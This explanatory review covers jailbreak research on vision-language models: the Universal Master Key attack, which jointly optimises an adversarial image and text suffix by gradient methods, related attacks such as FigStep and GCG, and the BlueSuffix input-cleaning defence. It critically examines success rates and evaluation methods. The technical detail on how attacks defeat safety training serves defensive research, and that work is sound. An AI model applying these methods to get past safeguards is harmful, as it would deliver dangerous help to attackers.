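# Fudan University's research on jailbreaking and defending vision-language models: the Universal Master Key, BlueSuffix and IDEATOR

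## Vision-language models and the attacks known by early 2024

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini are examples. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a violent crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give the harmful help anyway.

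In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, around Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang, published two jailbreak methods for VLMs and one defence. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Universal Master Key, an image and a piece of text optimised together, in May. Ruofan Wang of Fudan led that work, with co-authors from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company DataGrand, and it appeared at the ACM Multimedia conference in Melbourne in October. Yunhan Zhao led the October paper on BlueSuffix, a defence that cleans the input and adds protective text. That paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Wang also led the November paper on IDEATOR, in which one VLM attacks another, and it appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. All three papers build on attacks other researchers had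 published since mid-2023.

### How a VLM works

Most open VLMs of that period combined an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple example, which many early attacks targeted. In this model, the encoder turns an image's pixels into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers). The connector, a single linear layer, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, an open chatbot called Vicuna, then processes the image and word vectors as one sequence. Zhu and colleagues call the mapped image a "soft prompt" because it works like the words of a prompt, although its vectors need not match any real word.

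MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connector, leaving the encoder and Vicuna unchanged. The first stage used about 5 million pairs of images and captions and took ten hours on four graphics processors. The second used 3,500 detailed image descriptions and took about seven minutes. Neither stage was meant to teach refusal. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) points out that MiniGPT-4 inherits its guardrails from Vicuna, whose makers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna learned those guardrails from text, so they may not respond to the same harmful idea when it arrives as image vectors.

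*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,680 questions in 13 risk scenarios, each paired with three images, for a total of 5,040 cases. In the image versions, the harmful subject appears only in the image, not in the written question. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaVA-1.5, plain text questions drew a harmful answer 41% of the time on average. A generated picture of the subject raised this to 45%, and an image with the key phrase written on it raised it to 72%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relevant image activates the connector, which developers usually train on data without safety examples. Their averages give more support to a narrower claim, that the model is more likely to answer a harmful question when the key words are written in an image. The plain-text average is high partly because five of the scenarios cover political, legal,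 financial and health questions, and the model answered 79% to 95% of those in plain text. For illegal activity, the rates were 5% with plain text, 23% with a generated picture and 79% with the key phrase written on an image.

The weakness persists in later models. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 17 recent models and described cross-modal vulnerabilities that easily bypass safeguards built for one type of input.

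### Access, success and the judge

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot does. Some attacks fall in between. Those in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) need only the image encoder, which many VLMs take unchanged from public sources. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 65 studies, of which 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access.

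A universal attack is one fixed image or string meant to work with any harmful request. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one used to build it. This matters because an attacker can prepare an image on an open model and use it against a closed one.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds the model's output harmful. The judge may be a person, another model or a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty stock phrases, most of them typical of refusals.

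This choice can change the ASR a lot. Suppose a tester sends a model ten harmful requests, once each. The model refuses four in the usual words, agrees to three but writes nothing harmful, and gives real harmful help with the last three. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases counts six successes, an ASR of 60%, while a person who reads the answers counts three, or 30%. The ASR also rises if the tester tries each request five times and counts a success when any try works. If each try has an independent 30% chance, the ASR by the person's count becomes 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the rise is usually smaller.

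Published results show that an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing how answers were judged and how many tries were allowed. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, reported an ASR of 33% on the model InstructBLIP. This falls to 6% if answers that partly just describe the image or merely repeat the request are excluded, leaving only direct harmful answers. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, judged every answer by hand but counted a success if any of five tries worked. On LLaVA, a single try already gave 82%. On two other models, a single try gave at most 60%, and three tries brought both above 80%.

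### Two ways to search for an attack

Researchers with white-box access can let a computer search for a jailbreak. They choose a target text *y* and define a loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that text. For an image *x* and a request *t*, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x, t).

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from earlier research on image classifiers, lowers this loss by changing pixels. Pixel values are close to continuous, so the gradient gives a useful direction for every pixel at once. Each step moves all pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then "projects" the result back into the set of permitted images:

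x ← Π[x − α · sign(∇ₓL)],

where α is the step size and Π the projection. The permitted set can contain every valid image, or only images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε per pixel, which keeps the change hard to see.

Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a token (a word or part of a word) is either in the prompt or not. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got round this with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the request. GCG uses the gradient to estimate which single-token swaps are likely to lower the loss, tests a sample of them on the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats. The target is a reply that opens by agreeing to the request, since a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Using the total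 loss over many requests produces a universal suffix.

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, which includes about 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime and dangerous acts. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix optimised on 25 of these instructions worked for 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. Some suffixes also transferred to commercial models. The best single short suffix worked 34.5% of the time on GPT-4, and the success rate rose to 46.9% when an attack counted as successful if any of several suffixes worked. On Claude 2, the success rate stayed at about 2%.

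An attacker can search over far more images than texts. Qi and colleagues calculate that an image in MiniGPT-4 takes up as many positions as 32 tokens of text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are roughly 10^128 different texts of that length, compared with about 10^362,507 different images.

### Attacks through the image

In June 2023, Qi et al. published a visual attack that the Fudan papers call VAJM or VAA. They used PGD to optimise a single universal image, with no text request, to make the model output 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions in four categories, a set that the Fudan group later reused. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged them by hand. The table gives the ASR on MiniGPT-4 in per cent, along with the result of a text attack that they optimised for the same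 target.

| Category | Harmless image | Adversarial image | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 26.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence or crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The image also raised the ASR for disinformation and violent crime, although the 66 sentences were about neither. MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests in two categories without any attack (first column), so its weak safeguards account for part of the final figure.

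Attack images transferred unevenly between models. Qi and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and scored the outputs with an automatic toxicity classifier. On a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, the share of toxic outputs rose from 9% to 18% with an image made on MiniGPT-4, and to 52% with an image made on the LLaVA model itself. They also tried a defence that adds noise to the image and then restores it with an image-generating model. This brought toxicity on MiniGPT-4 close to its normal level in most settings, though they warned that an attacker who knows of the defence might get past it.

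In February 2024, Niu and colleagues changed the target of their image attack to an opening that agrees to the request, as in GCG. An image optimised on 25 requests reached an ASR of 92% on 100 new ones with a Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4. When they had to hide the attack as a slight change to ordinary photographs, the ASR on the same model was much lower, ranging from 0% for requests about suicide to 38% for requests about bombs. When they used two images and counted a success if either worked, the attack transferred to mPLUG-Owl2 with an ASR of 59% and to LLaVA with an ASR of 28%.

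FigStep, which Gong and colleagues published in November 2023, needs only black-box access. It puts the harmful request into a picture as written text and adds a harmless-looking typed instruction. Across six open models, the average ASR rose from 44.8% for plain requests to 82.5%. The effect of moving the request into the picture is clearest in a smaller test with 50 questions on the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4, where the ASR rose from 30% when all the words were typed to 90%.

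Gong and colleagues also examined the internal representations of three models. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmless and forbidden questions formed separate clusters when typed, but the clusters overlapped when the questions were presented as images. This fits the idea that safety training on text does not carry over to images. The third model, CogVLM, did not separate the two kinds of question in either format, so the explanation may not hold for every model design.

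### Beliefs about text attacks

By early 2024 many researchers regarded the image as the weak point of a VLM. Wang and colleagues describe a "prevailing consensus" that text attacks alone do not work against well-aligned VLMs, citing *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023). In that paper, the text attacks available in June 2023 made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases, while image attacks succeeded every time on every VLM tested.

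But Carlini and colleagues found that the text attacks were too weak to show whether the models were robust. They tested both attacks on problems that a brute-force search had already solved, and the better one solved only 11% of them. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, and a month later GCG did so on text-only models.

The evidence for VLMs was mixed. Gong and colleagues ran GCG against the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4 on 150 requests that had failed in plain form. GCG succeeded on none of the requests about illegal activity and on 10% of those about hate speech and malware. Qi and colleagues found that their text attack was weaker than their image attack even with about 12 times the computation, but cautioned that better methods for searching text might narrow the gap.

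In April 2024, a month before the Universal Master Key, *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that text jailbreaks written for language models often work on VLMs too. Luo and colleagues started from RedTeam-2K, their own set of 2,000 harmful requests under 16 safety policies, which draws partly on AdvBench. They turned these requests into about 90,000 text jailbreaks and kept the 5,000 that had broken the most language models. Then they paired each one with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture. The ASR was high on ten open VLMs, and the jailbreaks worked whatever the image was. This shows that text could still break many open VLMs and that the supposed consensus was too broad. It does not give the success rate of a typical text attack, because Luo and colleagues had selected the strongest prompts.

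## May 2024: attacking image and text together with full access to the model

The Universal Master Key (UMK) consists of one image and one text suffix, which an attacker attaches to any harmful request. Wang and colleagues assume white-box access and a single exchange with the model. They consider white-box access realistic because open VLMs already contain enough knowledge to give dangerous help, so an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak a closed one.

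### Toxic but off-task, agreeable but harmless

A model can stop refusing and still not give the attacker anything useful. Wang and colleagues saw this on MiniGPT-4 with an image that Qi et al. had optimised without any request. Given this image, the model often produced abuse instead of doing the task. In one example, it answered a request for a computer virus with a rant about humans as carriers of a virus and wrote no code.

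Training only for an opening that agrees to the request, as GCG does, caused the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues built an image-only version of GCG to test this. When they asked for a message encouraging self-harm, the model began as if to write one, then urged the reader to seek help. They argue that a model that has agreed to a task still has to reconcile it with its safety training.

### The two objectives

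UMK combines both kinds of training, one after the other. The first stage uses the objective of Qi et al. The image *x* starts as random noise, and PGD changes its pixels to lower

L₁(x) = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x, ∅),

where the cᵢ are the same 66 derogatory sentences that Qi et al. used and ∅ means that there is no text input. This makes the model more likely to produce harmful text whenever it sees the image.

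The second stage continues with that image and adds a suffix *s*. It lowers

L₂(x, s) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, tⱼ ∥ s),

where the tⱼ are 66 requests from AdvBench, ∥ means that the suffix follows the request, and yⱼ is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. As in GCG, the sum over many requests is meant to make the result universal.

Because the language model processes image and text together, a single gradient computation covers both. PGD then updates the image, and GCG updates the suffix. The second stage omits L₁, so Wang and colleagues rely on the image to keep its toxic effect while they optimise it for a different objective.

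### The main test

Wang and colleagues tested UMK on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4, with 100 AdvBench requests that they had not used for training. They judged the answers by hand and counted an answer as a success only if it was harmful, relevant and useful. In the table, "toxicity" stands for the first objective and "agreement" for the second.

| Attack | Optimised input | Objective | ASR (%) |
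|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 37 |
| GCG | Suffix | Agreement | 50 |
| Visual attack of Qi et al. | Image | Toxicity | 64 |
| Image-only GCG | Image | Agreement | 83 |
| UMK without the suffix | Image | Both | 89 |
| UMK without the toxicity stage | Image and suffix | Agreement | 92 |
| UMK | Image and suffix | Both | 96 |

The group's later IDEATOR paper reports 94% for a rerun of UMK. UMK reached 100% on the 66 training requests, so its success rate dropped only slightly on new ones, while GCG's fell from 68% to 50%.

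UMK's 96% ASR overstates the attack's effect, because MiniGPT-4 gave harmful help with 37 of the 100 requests without any attack, so UMK added 59 points. Much of its gain over earlier attacks also comes from an earlier idea. Using GCG's objective on an image instead of a suffix raised the ASR from 50% to 83%, and Niu and colleagues had published an image attack of that kind three months before. UMK's two additions, the toxicity stage and the suffix, account for the remaining 13 points.

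The test is too small to show how much each addition contributes. If the samples are independent, the toxicity stage's 4-point gain, from 92% to 96%, has a standard error of about 3 points. The suffix adds 7 points with the toxicity stage and 9 without it, each about two standard errors. The combined gain of 13 points is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, which would show how much the ASR varies from one optimised key to the next. They also don't report how many people judged the answers, or whether the judges knew which attack had produced them.

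### A second set of requests

Wang and colleagues also used the 40 requests from the study by Qi et al. They sampled five answers to each and again judged them by hand. The table gives the ASR in per cent. The "Two images" column is a control in which a second optimised image replaces the suffix.

| Category | No attack | GCG | Visual attack of Qi et al. | Image-only GCG | Two images | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
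| Identity attack | 30.8 | 49.2 | 81.5 | 66.2 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Disinformation | 53.3 | 48.9 | 82.2 | 64.4 | 68.9 | 95.6 |
| Violence or crime | 57.3 | 57.3 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Hostility to humanity ("X-risk") | 33.3 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 46.7 |

These percentages are consistent with categories of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests, 40 in total. Based on those sizes, UMK drew 181 harmful answers out of 200 (about 91%), compared with 163 (about 82%) for the visual attack of Qi et al., 136 (68%) for image-only GCG and 92 (46%) for the requests without an attack.

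UMK did worse than the visual attack of Qi et al. only in the X-risk category. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because most of the X-risk requests are questions, while UMK's training requests were instructions. But every score in this category is a multiple of one fifteenth, which fits three requests with five answers each. If so, UMK's 46.7% and the visual attack's 60% represent 7 and 9 harmful answers out of 15, a difference too small to need an explanation.

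Of the two image attacks, image-only GCG did better on AdvBench, the source of its training requests, while the visual attack of Qi et al. did better on the requests Qi et al. had written. Each was ahead on the requests closer to its training material. UMK trained on both kinds of material, which may explain part of its lead on both tests.

A third test used only the image, without the suffix, and 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automatic classifier found some form of toxicity in 77% of the outputs with UMK's image, 67% with the image of Qi et al. and 34% with no image attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second stage made the image more toxic. The breakdown by type suggests something narrower:

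- **Profanity** was more common with UMK's image than with that of Qi et al. (63% against 43%).
- **Attacks on people's identity** were less common (7% against 18%).
- **Severe toxicity** was also less common (1.7% against 7.7%), and close to the 1.2% without an attack.

UMK's first stage repeats the attack of Qi et al., so this comparison shows roughly what the second stage changed. The second stage seems to have weakened much of the hostility from the first while making the model swear more.

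### What the suffix contributes

Wang and colleagues used the two-image control to check whether UMK works better only because the attacker controls more of the input. In MiniGPT-4, a second image takes up 32 token positions and the suffix takes up 20, so the image gives the attacker more room for optimisation. The second image still did worse than the suffix in all four categories. With two images, the model often agreed twice, or agreed and then stopped.

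This supports the use of text, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the control. Developers usually train VLMs on one image at a time, so a second image may impair the model's answers for reasons unrelated to the attack. In the main test, which is a cleaner comparison, removing the suffix lowered the ASR from 96% to 89%.

They also show that the loss falls after each change to the suffix, even late in the optimisation. This is weaker evidence, because GCG selects changes that give a low loss, so some fall is almost guaranteed.

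The text attack remained weak on its own. GCG raised the ASR from 37% to 50% on AdvBench and from 46% to about 52% on the 40 requests. An optimised suffix probably helps an image that already works, but these results don't show that the suffix alone can reliably jailbreak a VLM.

### Why the key rarely fits another model

Wang and colleagues name poor transfer between models as UMK's main limitation, but give no figures for it. VLMs differ in architecture, weights and how they split text into tokens. UMK is close to gibberish, and the researchers believe its meaning varies from one model to another.

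*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, published by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues in July 2024, showed that the problem was much wider. They optimised universal images on more than 40 open VLMs and had Claude 3 Opus judge whether the answers were both harmful and useful. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

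Attack images transferred only between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four VLMs that started from identical weights and differed only in some of their training data. An image made on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the model it was made for. When they attacked eight related models together, the image worked almost fully on most of the related models they had left out. It never worked on a related model whose developers had first trained the connector separately, which suggests that the way image vectors enter the language model matters a lot for transfer.

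Schaeffer and colleagues also question the transfer that Niu and colleagues reported. Niu's team gave no baseline for the target models without an attack, and its success rate of roughly 25% on LLaVA is about what Schaeffer's team found on its own models with no attack. For one published example, LLaVA gave nearly the same answer when it received no image.

One possible reason for the failures is that an image can take so many forms. An attacker can fit it to eight models at once without finding anything that a ninth would respond to. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more precise account. They describe a network as

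f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ turns the input into an internal representation and *w* reads the output from it. A second network can compute exactly the same function with a rotated representation. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both. A change δ to the representation shifts the first output by w · δ but the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random and δ is the strongest attack of its size on the first network, its effect on the second is zero on average, and typically about 1/√H of its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is less than 2%.

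Gupta and colleagues treat a text attack as a change to the input and an image attack as a change to the representation, because the language model receives the image as vectors from the connector. This is a simplification, because an image is also an input, but it fits their experiments. Text suffixes optimised on two VLMs worked on up to 100% of requests on some other VLMs but failed completely on others. Attack images transferred only when the models' internal representations were closely aligned.

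By this account, UMK's suffix should be more likely to transfer than its image. But Wang and colleagues optimised the suffix on a single model and with a single image, so the optimisation didn't require it to work with others.

### Later attacks and retests

Xingjun Ma co-authored three later papers that try to improve transfer. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimises an image on an open base model so that it also works on fine-tuned copies, which companies often make for their own products. It reports an ASR of 87% to 93% on copies of the open model Qwen2-VL-7B with extra safety training. Ordinary image attacks dropped to 0% on copies whose image encoder had changed. Success was judged by a keyword check, so the model may have agreed to a request without giving useful help. The images transferred poorly to the next generation, Qwen2.5-VL, and to GPT-4o. This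 fits the pattern of transfer between closely related models, but an attacker now needs only the public base model instead of several related models.

In their NeurIPS paper *JailBound*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) again optimise image and text together, guided by the model's internal distinction between safe and unsafe requests. They report an average ASR of 94% with white-box access and 67% on three commercial models. They also tested UMK on those commercial models, where it appeared to transfer. The ASR rose from 32% to 51% on GPT-4o, from 19% to 52% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 20% to 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

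Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result for UMK in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They made the key on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models. The average ASR on AdvBench was 5% with the key and 6% without an attack. On another set of requests, the key lowered the average ASR from 41% without an attack to 20%.

Differences in how the studies judged success may explain much of this disagreement. Song and colleagues count any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, including a confused reply to a meaningless suffix. Their list also contains common words such as "however", so harmful answers can be counted as failures. Cui and colleagues used a classifier that requires clearly harmful content, which makes their result the better guide to whether UMK transfers. The two studies also used different target models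 and requests, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

In the same retest, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful help with only 0.4% of AdvBench requests without an attack, but with 70% under the white-box UMK attack. The attack therefore doesn't depend on MiniGPT-4's weak safeguards. However, the answers were often of limited use, with an average quality score of 0.36 out of 1.

Cui and colleagues' own attack, UltraBreak, optimises a single image on one open model, favouring visual patterns that many models recognise. Its average ASR on AdvBench was 52% on the five other open models, so an attacker can sometimes overcome poor transfer using only one model. The gain was smaller on three small commercial models, from 20% to 32%. The ASR was 26% on GPT-5, compared with 24% without an attack, and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 30% without one. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the large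 difference in size between these models and the one they used to make the image.

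## October 2024: BlueSuffix, a defence that cleans and extends the input

Five months after UMK, *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence for both image and text. It changes the VLM's input rather than the model, so it needs only black-box access, and a company could use it with a commercial model as well as an open one. Some earlier black-box defences, such as CIDER, detect and reject suspicious inputs. BlueSuffix instead passes every input on to the VLM, after changing it so that the VLM can more easily recognise and refuse a harmful request.

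### One request, three steps

Suppose an attacker sends a photograph with small adversarial changes to its pixels, along with a harmful request in disguised wording.

The image goes to a purifier called DiffPure, which other researchers published in 2022. It works like the defence that Qi and colleagues tried on their own attack. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, first adds random noise ε in S small steps:

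xₛ = √αₛ · xₛ₋₁ + √(1 − αₛ) · ε.

The model then removes the noise step by step, which produces a natural-looking image. The attack depends on a precise pattern of small changes, which the added noise obscures. After all the noising steps, the original pixel values have been multiplied by √A, where A is the product of all the αₛ, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − A). Take A = 0.9 and pixel values from −1 to 1. An adversarial change of 0.06 per pixel shrinks to about 0.057, but the noise's standard deviation is more than five times as large. Larger features of the photograph survive, and Zhao and colleagues report that cleaned images look almost the same as the originals.

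The text goes to a second purifier, either GPT-4o or the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This purifier is instructed to check the request for hidden risks and return it unchanged if there are none. Otherwise, it must identify how the request may disguise its purpose, then rewrite it so that another model will detect the danger and refuse.

Finally, a small language model adds a defensive suffix of fixed length to the rewritten text. The model is a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, with extra training for this task. For a harmful request, the suffix serves as a safety reminder. The VLM then receives the cleaned image, the rewritten request and the suffix.

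### Training the suffix generator

Zhao and colleagues trained the generator by reinforcement learning. For each rewritten request *x*, the generator π writes a suffix *s*, the VLM produces an answer *y*, and GPT-4o judges the answer. The reward R(y) is 1 for a benign answer and 0 for a harmful one. Training aims for

max E[R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

where π_ref is the original GPT-2 and the average E runs over the suffixes that π writes. The KL divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without this term, the generator could collapse into repeating one string that happens to earn the reward, even if the string is nonsense.

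The effect of β is clear from the best possible solution to this objective, which is a standard result:

π*(s | x) ∝ π_ref(s | x) · exp(r(s, x) / β),

where r is the probability that suffix *s* leads to a benign answer. With β = 0.2, for example, a suffix that always works gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over one that never works. A suffix that the original GPT-2 would almost never write still remains rare.

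The reward does not measure helpfulness, so a refusal and an irrelevant answer both score 1. All the training requests are jailbreaks, so a suffix that made the VLM refuse everything would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues found that a generator trained without the two purifiers can defend well but tends to do more damage to ordinary requests. They suggest that the purifiers weaken the attacks first, so the suffix needs to do less.

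### Results against a combined attack

The main test uses BAP, an attack that Zonghao Ying and colleagues published in June 2024. BAP combines a universal adversarial change to the image with a request that ChatGPT has reworded. Zhao and colleagues applied it to MM-SafetyBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Making the images requires white-box access to a model, so the researchers attacked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with images made on open models. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the 13 topics. The "safety prompt" is an optimised instruction placed before the request.

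| Model | No defence | DiffPure | Safety prompt | DiffPure and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.02 | 32.47 | 28.36 | 11.84 | 4.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.26 | 22.83 | 21.42 | 16.07 | 9.37 |
| InstructBLIP | 58.48 | 25.25 | 22.68 | 19.29 | 6.78 |
| Gemini (image made on LLaVA) | 40.98 | 2.73 | 2.22 | 2.92 | 0.47 |
| Gemini (image made on MiniGPT-4) | 41.07 | 1.43 | 1.77 | 2.10 | 0.30 |

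BlueSuffix had the lowest ASR on every model. Zhao and colleagues emphasise its lead of more than 23 points on LLaVA over defences that protect only the image or only the text. The combination of DiffPure and a safety prompt is a fairer comparison because it also protects both image and text. BlueSuffix's ASR was lower than that combination's by about 7 points on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and by 12.5 on InstructBLIP. On Gemini, either DiffPure or the safety prompt alone brought the ASR below 3%, which left little room for improvement.

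BlueSuffix also reduced the ASR to 0% on all four models under two image-only attacks, by Qi et al. and Niu et al., and two text-only attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The tests were small, with 40 requests for the Qi et al. attack and 100 for each of the others. Zero successes in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 40 with up to about 7%.

The two versions of the paper describe different training data. In the first version of *BlueSuffix* (2024), the generator was trained on BAP prompts from one MM-SafetyBench topic, financial advice. In the revised version, it was trained on BAP prompts from all 13 topics. The BAP results for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Gemini are identical in both. If the generator was trained on one topic, the table includes results for 12 topics it had not seen, but if it was trained on all 13, it had already seen every topic in the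 test. Neither version describes a separate set of test questions.

RedTeam-2K, the requests that Luo and colleagues collected, is therefore a better test of whether the defence generalises. Under BAP, the ASR fell from 80.20% to 7.05% on LLaVA, from 82.20% to 14.90% on MiniGPT-4 and from about 50% to about 2.5% on Gemini. The generator also worked for MiniGPT-4 and Gemini, although it was trained only on LLaVA's answers.

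Zhao and colleagues also sent the same requests in plain form, with ordinary images. BlueSuffix lowered the ASR for these from 33.80% to 8.00% on LLaVA and from 29.15% to 16.95% on MiniGPT-4. With the defence, the ASR on both models was slightly higher for plain requests than under BAP, so BlueSuffix seems to remove the attack's whole advantage. The remaining harmful answers probably come from requests that these models tend to answer even without an attack.

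### What each part contributes

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts separately and in pairs. The table gives the average ASR under BAP in per cent.

| Parts in use | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | Gemini (image made on LLaVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02 | 62.26 | 40.98 |
| Image purifier | 32.47 | 22.83 | 2.73 |
| Text purifier | 22.44 | 18.23 | 1.92 |
| Suffix | 22.63 | 16.70 | 1.78 |
| Image and text purifiers | 18.19 | 14.94 | 1.85 |
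| Image purifier and suffix | 19.77 | 14.28 | 1.46 |
| Text purifier and suffix | 15.42 | 14.11 | 1.35 |
| All three | 4.65 | 9.37 | 0.47 |

Either text part alone removes most of the harmful answers, and adding a second part helps fairly little. Adding the third makes a large difference on LLaVA, where the rate of harmful answers was 15.42% with the best pair and 4.65% with the full system. DiffPure with the safety prompt reached 11.84% on LLaVA, lower than any pair, so BlueSuffix needs all three parts to beat it on this model. That fixed prompt also worked better alongside image cleaning than GPT-4o's rewriting did (18.19%).

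Rewriting can also make things worse. Under BAP, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 4.19% of the financial-advice questions without a defence, but to 19.76% when the text purifier was the only defence. Zhao and colleagues explain that the VLM often detected the original attack, but answered the rewritten version and added a disclaimer. The full system lowered the rate on LLaVA to 2.40%, but the rate on MiniGPT-4 was 7.19%, up from 4.19% without a defence. The topic has about 170 questions, so the increase on MiniGPT-4 amounts to only about five answers.

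### The cost for ordinary users

To measure the effect on harmless requests, Zhao and colleagues gave LLaVA 500 general instructions from the AlpacaEval set, each with a harmless image. GPT-4o judged that LLaVA answered 81.60% properly without a defence and 78.00% with BlueSuffix, a loss of 18 answers. DiffPure alone scored 78.80%, the safety prompt 74.80% and the two together 74.00%. BlueSuffix was safer and less disruptive than the strongest simple alternative.

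This test probably misses some of BlueSuffix's drawbacks. AlpacaEval's instructions are text and don't depend on the image, so cleaning could blur a small label or a line in a chart without affecting the score. General instructions also include few legitimate requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and the text purifier is most likely to cause unnecessary refusals on such requests. BlueSuffix also has to run the diffusion model and call another language model before the VLM can start to answer each request.

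### Does the suffix use the image?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the suffix protects against attacks that work across image and text because it draws on information from both. But the generator takes only text as input. The image influences it only during training, by affecting the VLM's answer and therefore the reward. After training, if two users send the same text with different images, the generator samples from the same suffixes with the same probabilities.

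Zhao and colleagues estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They used 50 cleaned jailbreak inputs that LLaVA handled safely with or without a suffix. The mutual information with the output was 1.4093 for the image, 2.7756 for the text and 4.3667 for both. Including the suffix raised it to 4.4728, and they call this increase "strong evidence" that the suffix improves the use of cross-modal information.

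The rise is weak evidence, because adding a variable can never lower true mutual information. For image V, text T, suffix S and output Y, the chain rule gives

I(V, T, S; Y) = I(V, T; Y) + I(S; Y | V, T),

and the last term is never negative. Any suffix that affects the answer at all would raise the total, including one written without regard to the image. The observed rise is also only about 2%, from an estimate based on 50 examples. The formula assumes the same outputs in both measurements. If Zhao and colleagues compared answers produced with and without the suffix, the rise could simply reflect a difference between the two sets of answers.

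A better test would train a second generator with blank or shuffled images and compare the two defences. If both worked equally well, the suffix would be a general safety reminder. The transfer to other models fits this simpler explanation, since a suffix trained on LLaVA's answers also helped Gemini, which processes images differently. The ablation does show that the suffix is useful, as adding it to the two purifiers lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA from 18.19% to 4.65%.

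The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes CoDefend, a later defence that ties image and text together more closely. CoDefend jointly trains an image purifier and a generator of protective opening text, whereas BlueSuffix uses an existing image purifier unchanged.

### The role of GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues describe the text purifier as rewriting a request without altering its meaning. But they also instruct GPT-4o to look for hidden risks and expose them, so part of the protection comes from GPT-4o's own judgement about what is harmful. In effect, a much stronger model than LLaVA or MiniGPT-4 screens the request first, which doesn't happen in the simple baselines. The published baselines don't include a natural comparison, letting GPT-4o block whatever it considers dangerous.

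The results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct partly address this objection. With this much smaller open model as the rewriter, the ASR was 4.98% on LLaVA, 6.16% on MiniGPT-4 and below 1% on Gemini. These results are about as good as those with GPT-4o, and better on MiniGPT-4. BlueSuffix therefore doesn't need a leading commercial model, but it may still need a rewriter with good safety training, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct also has.

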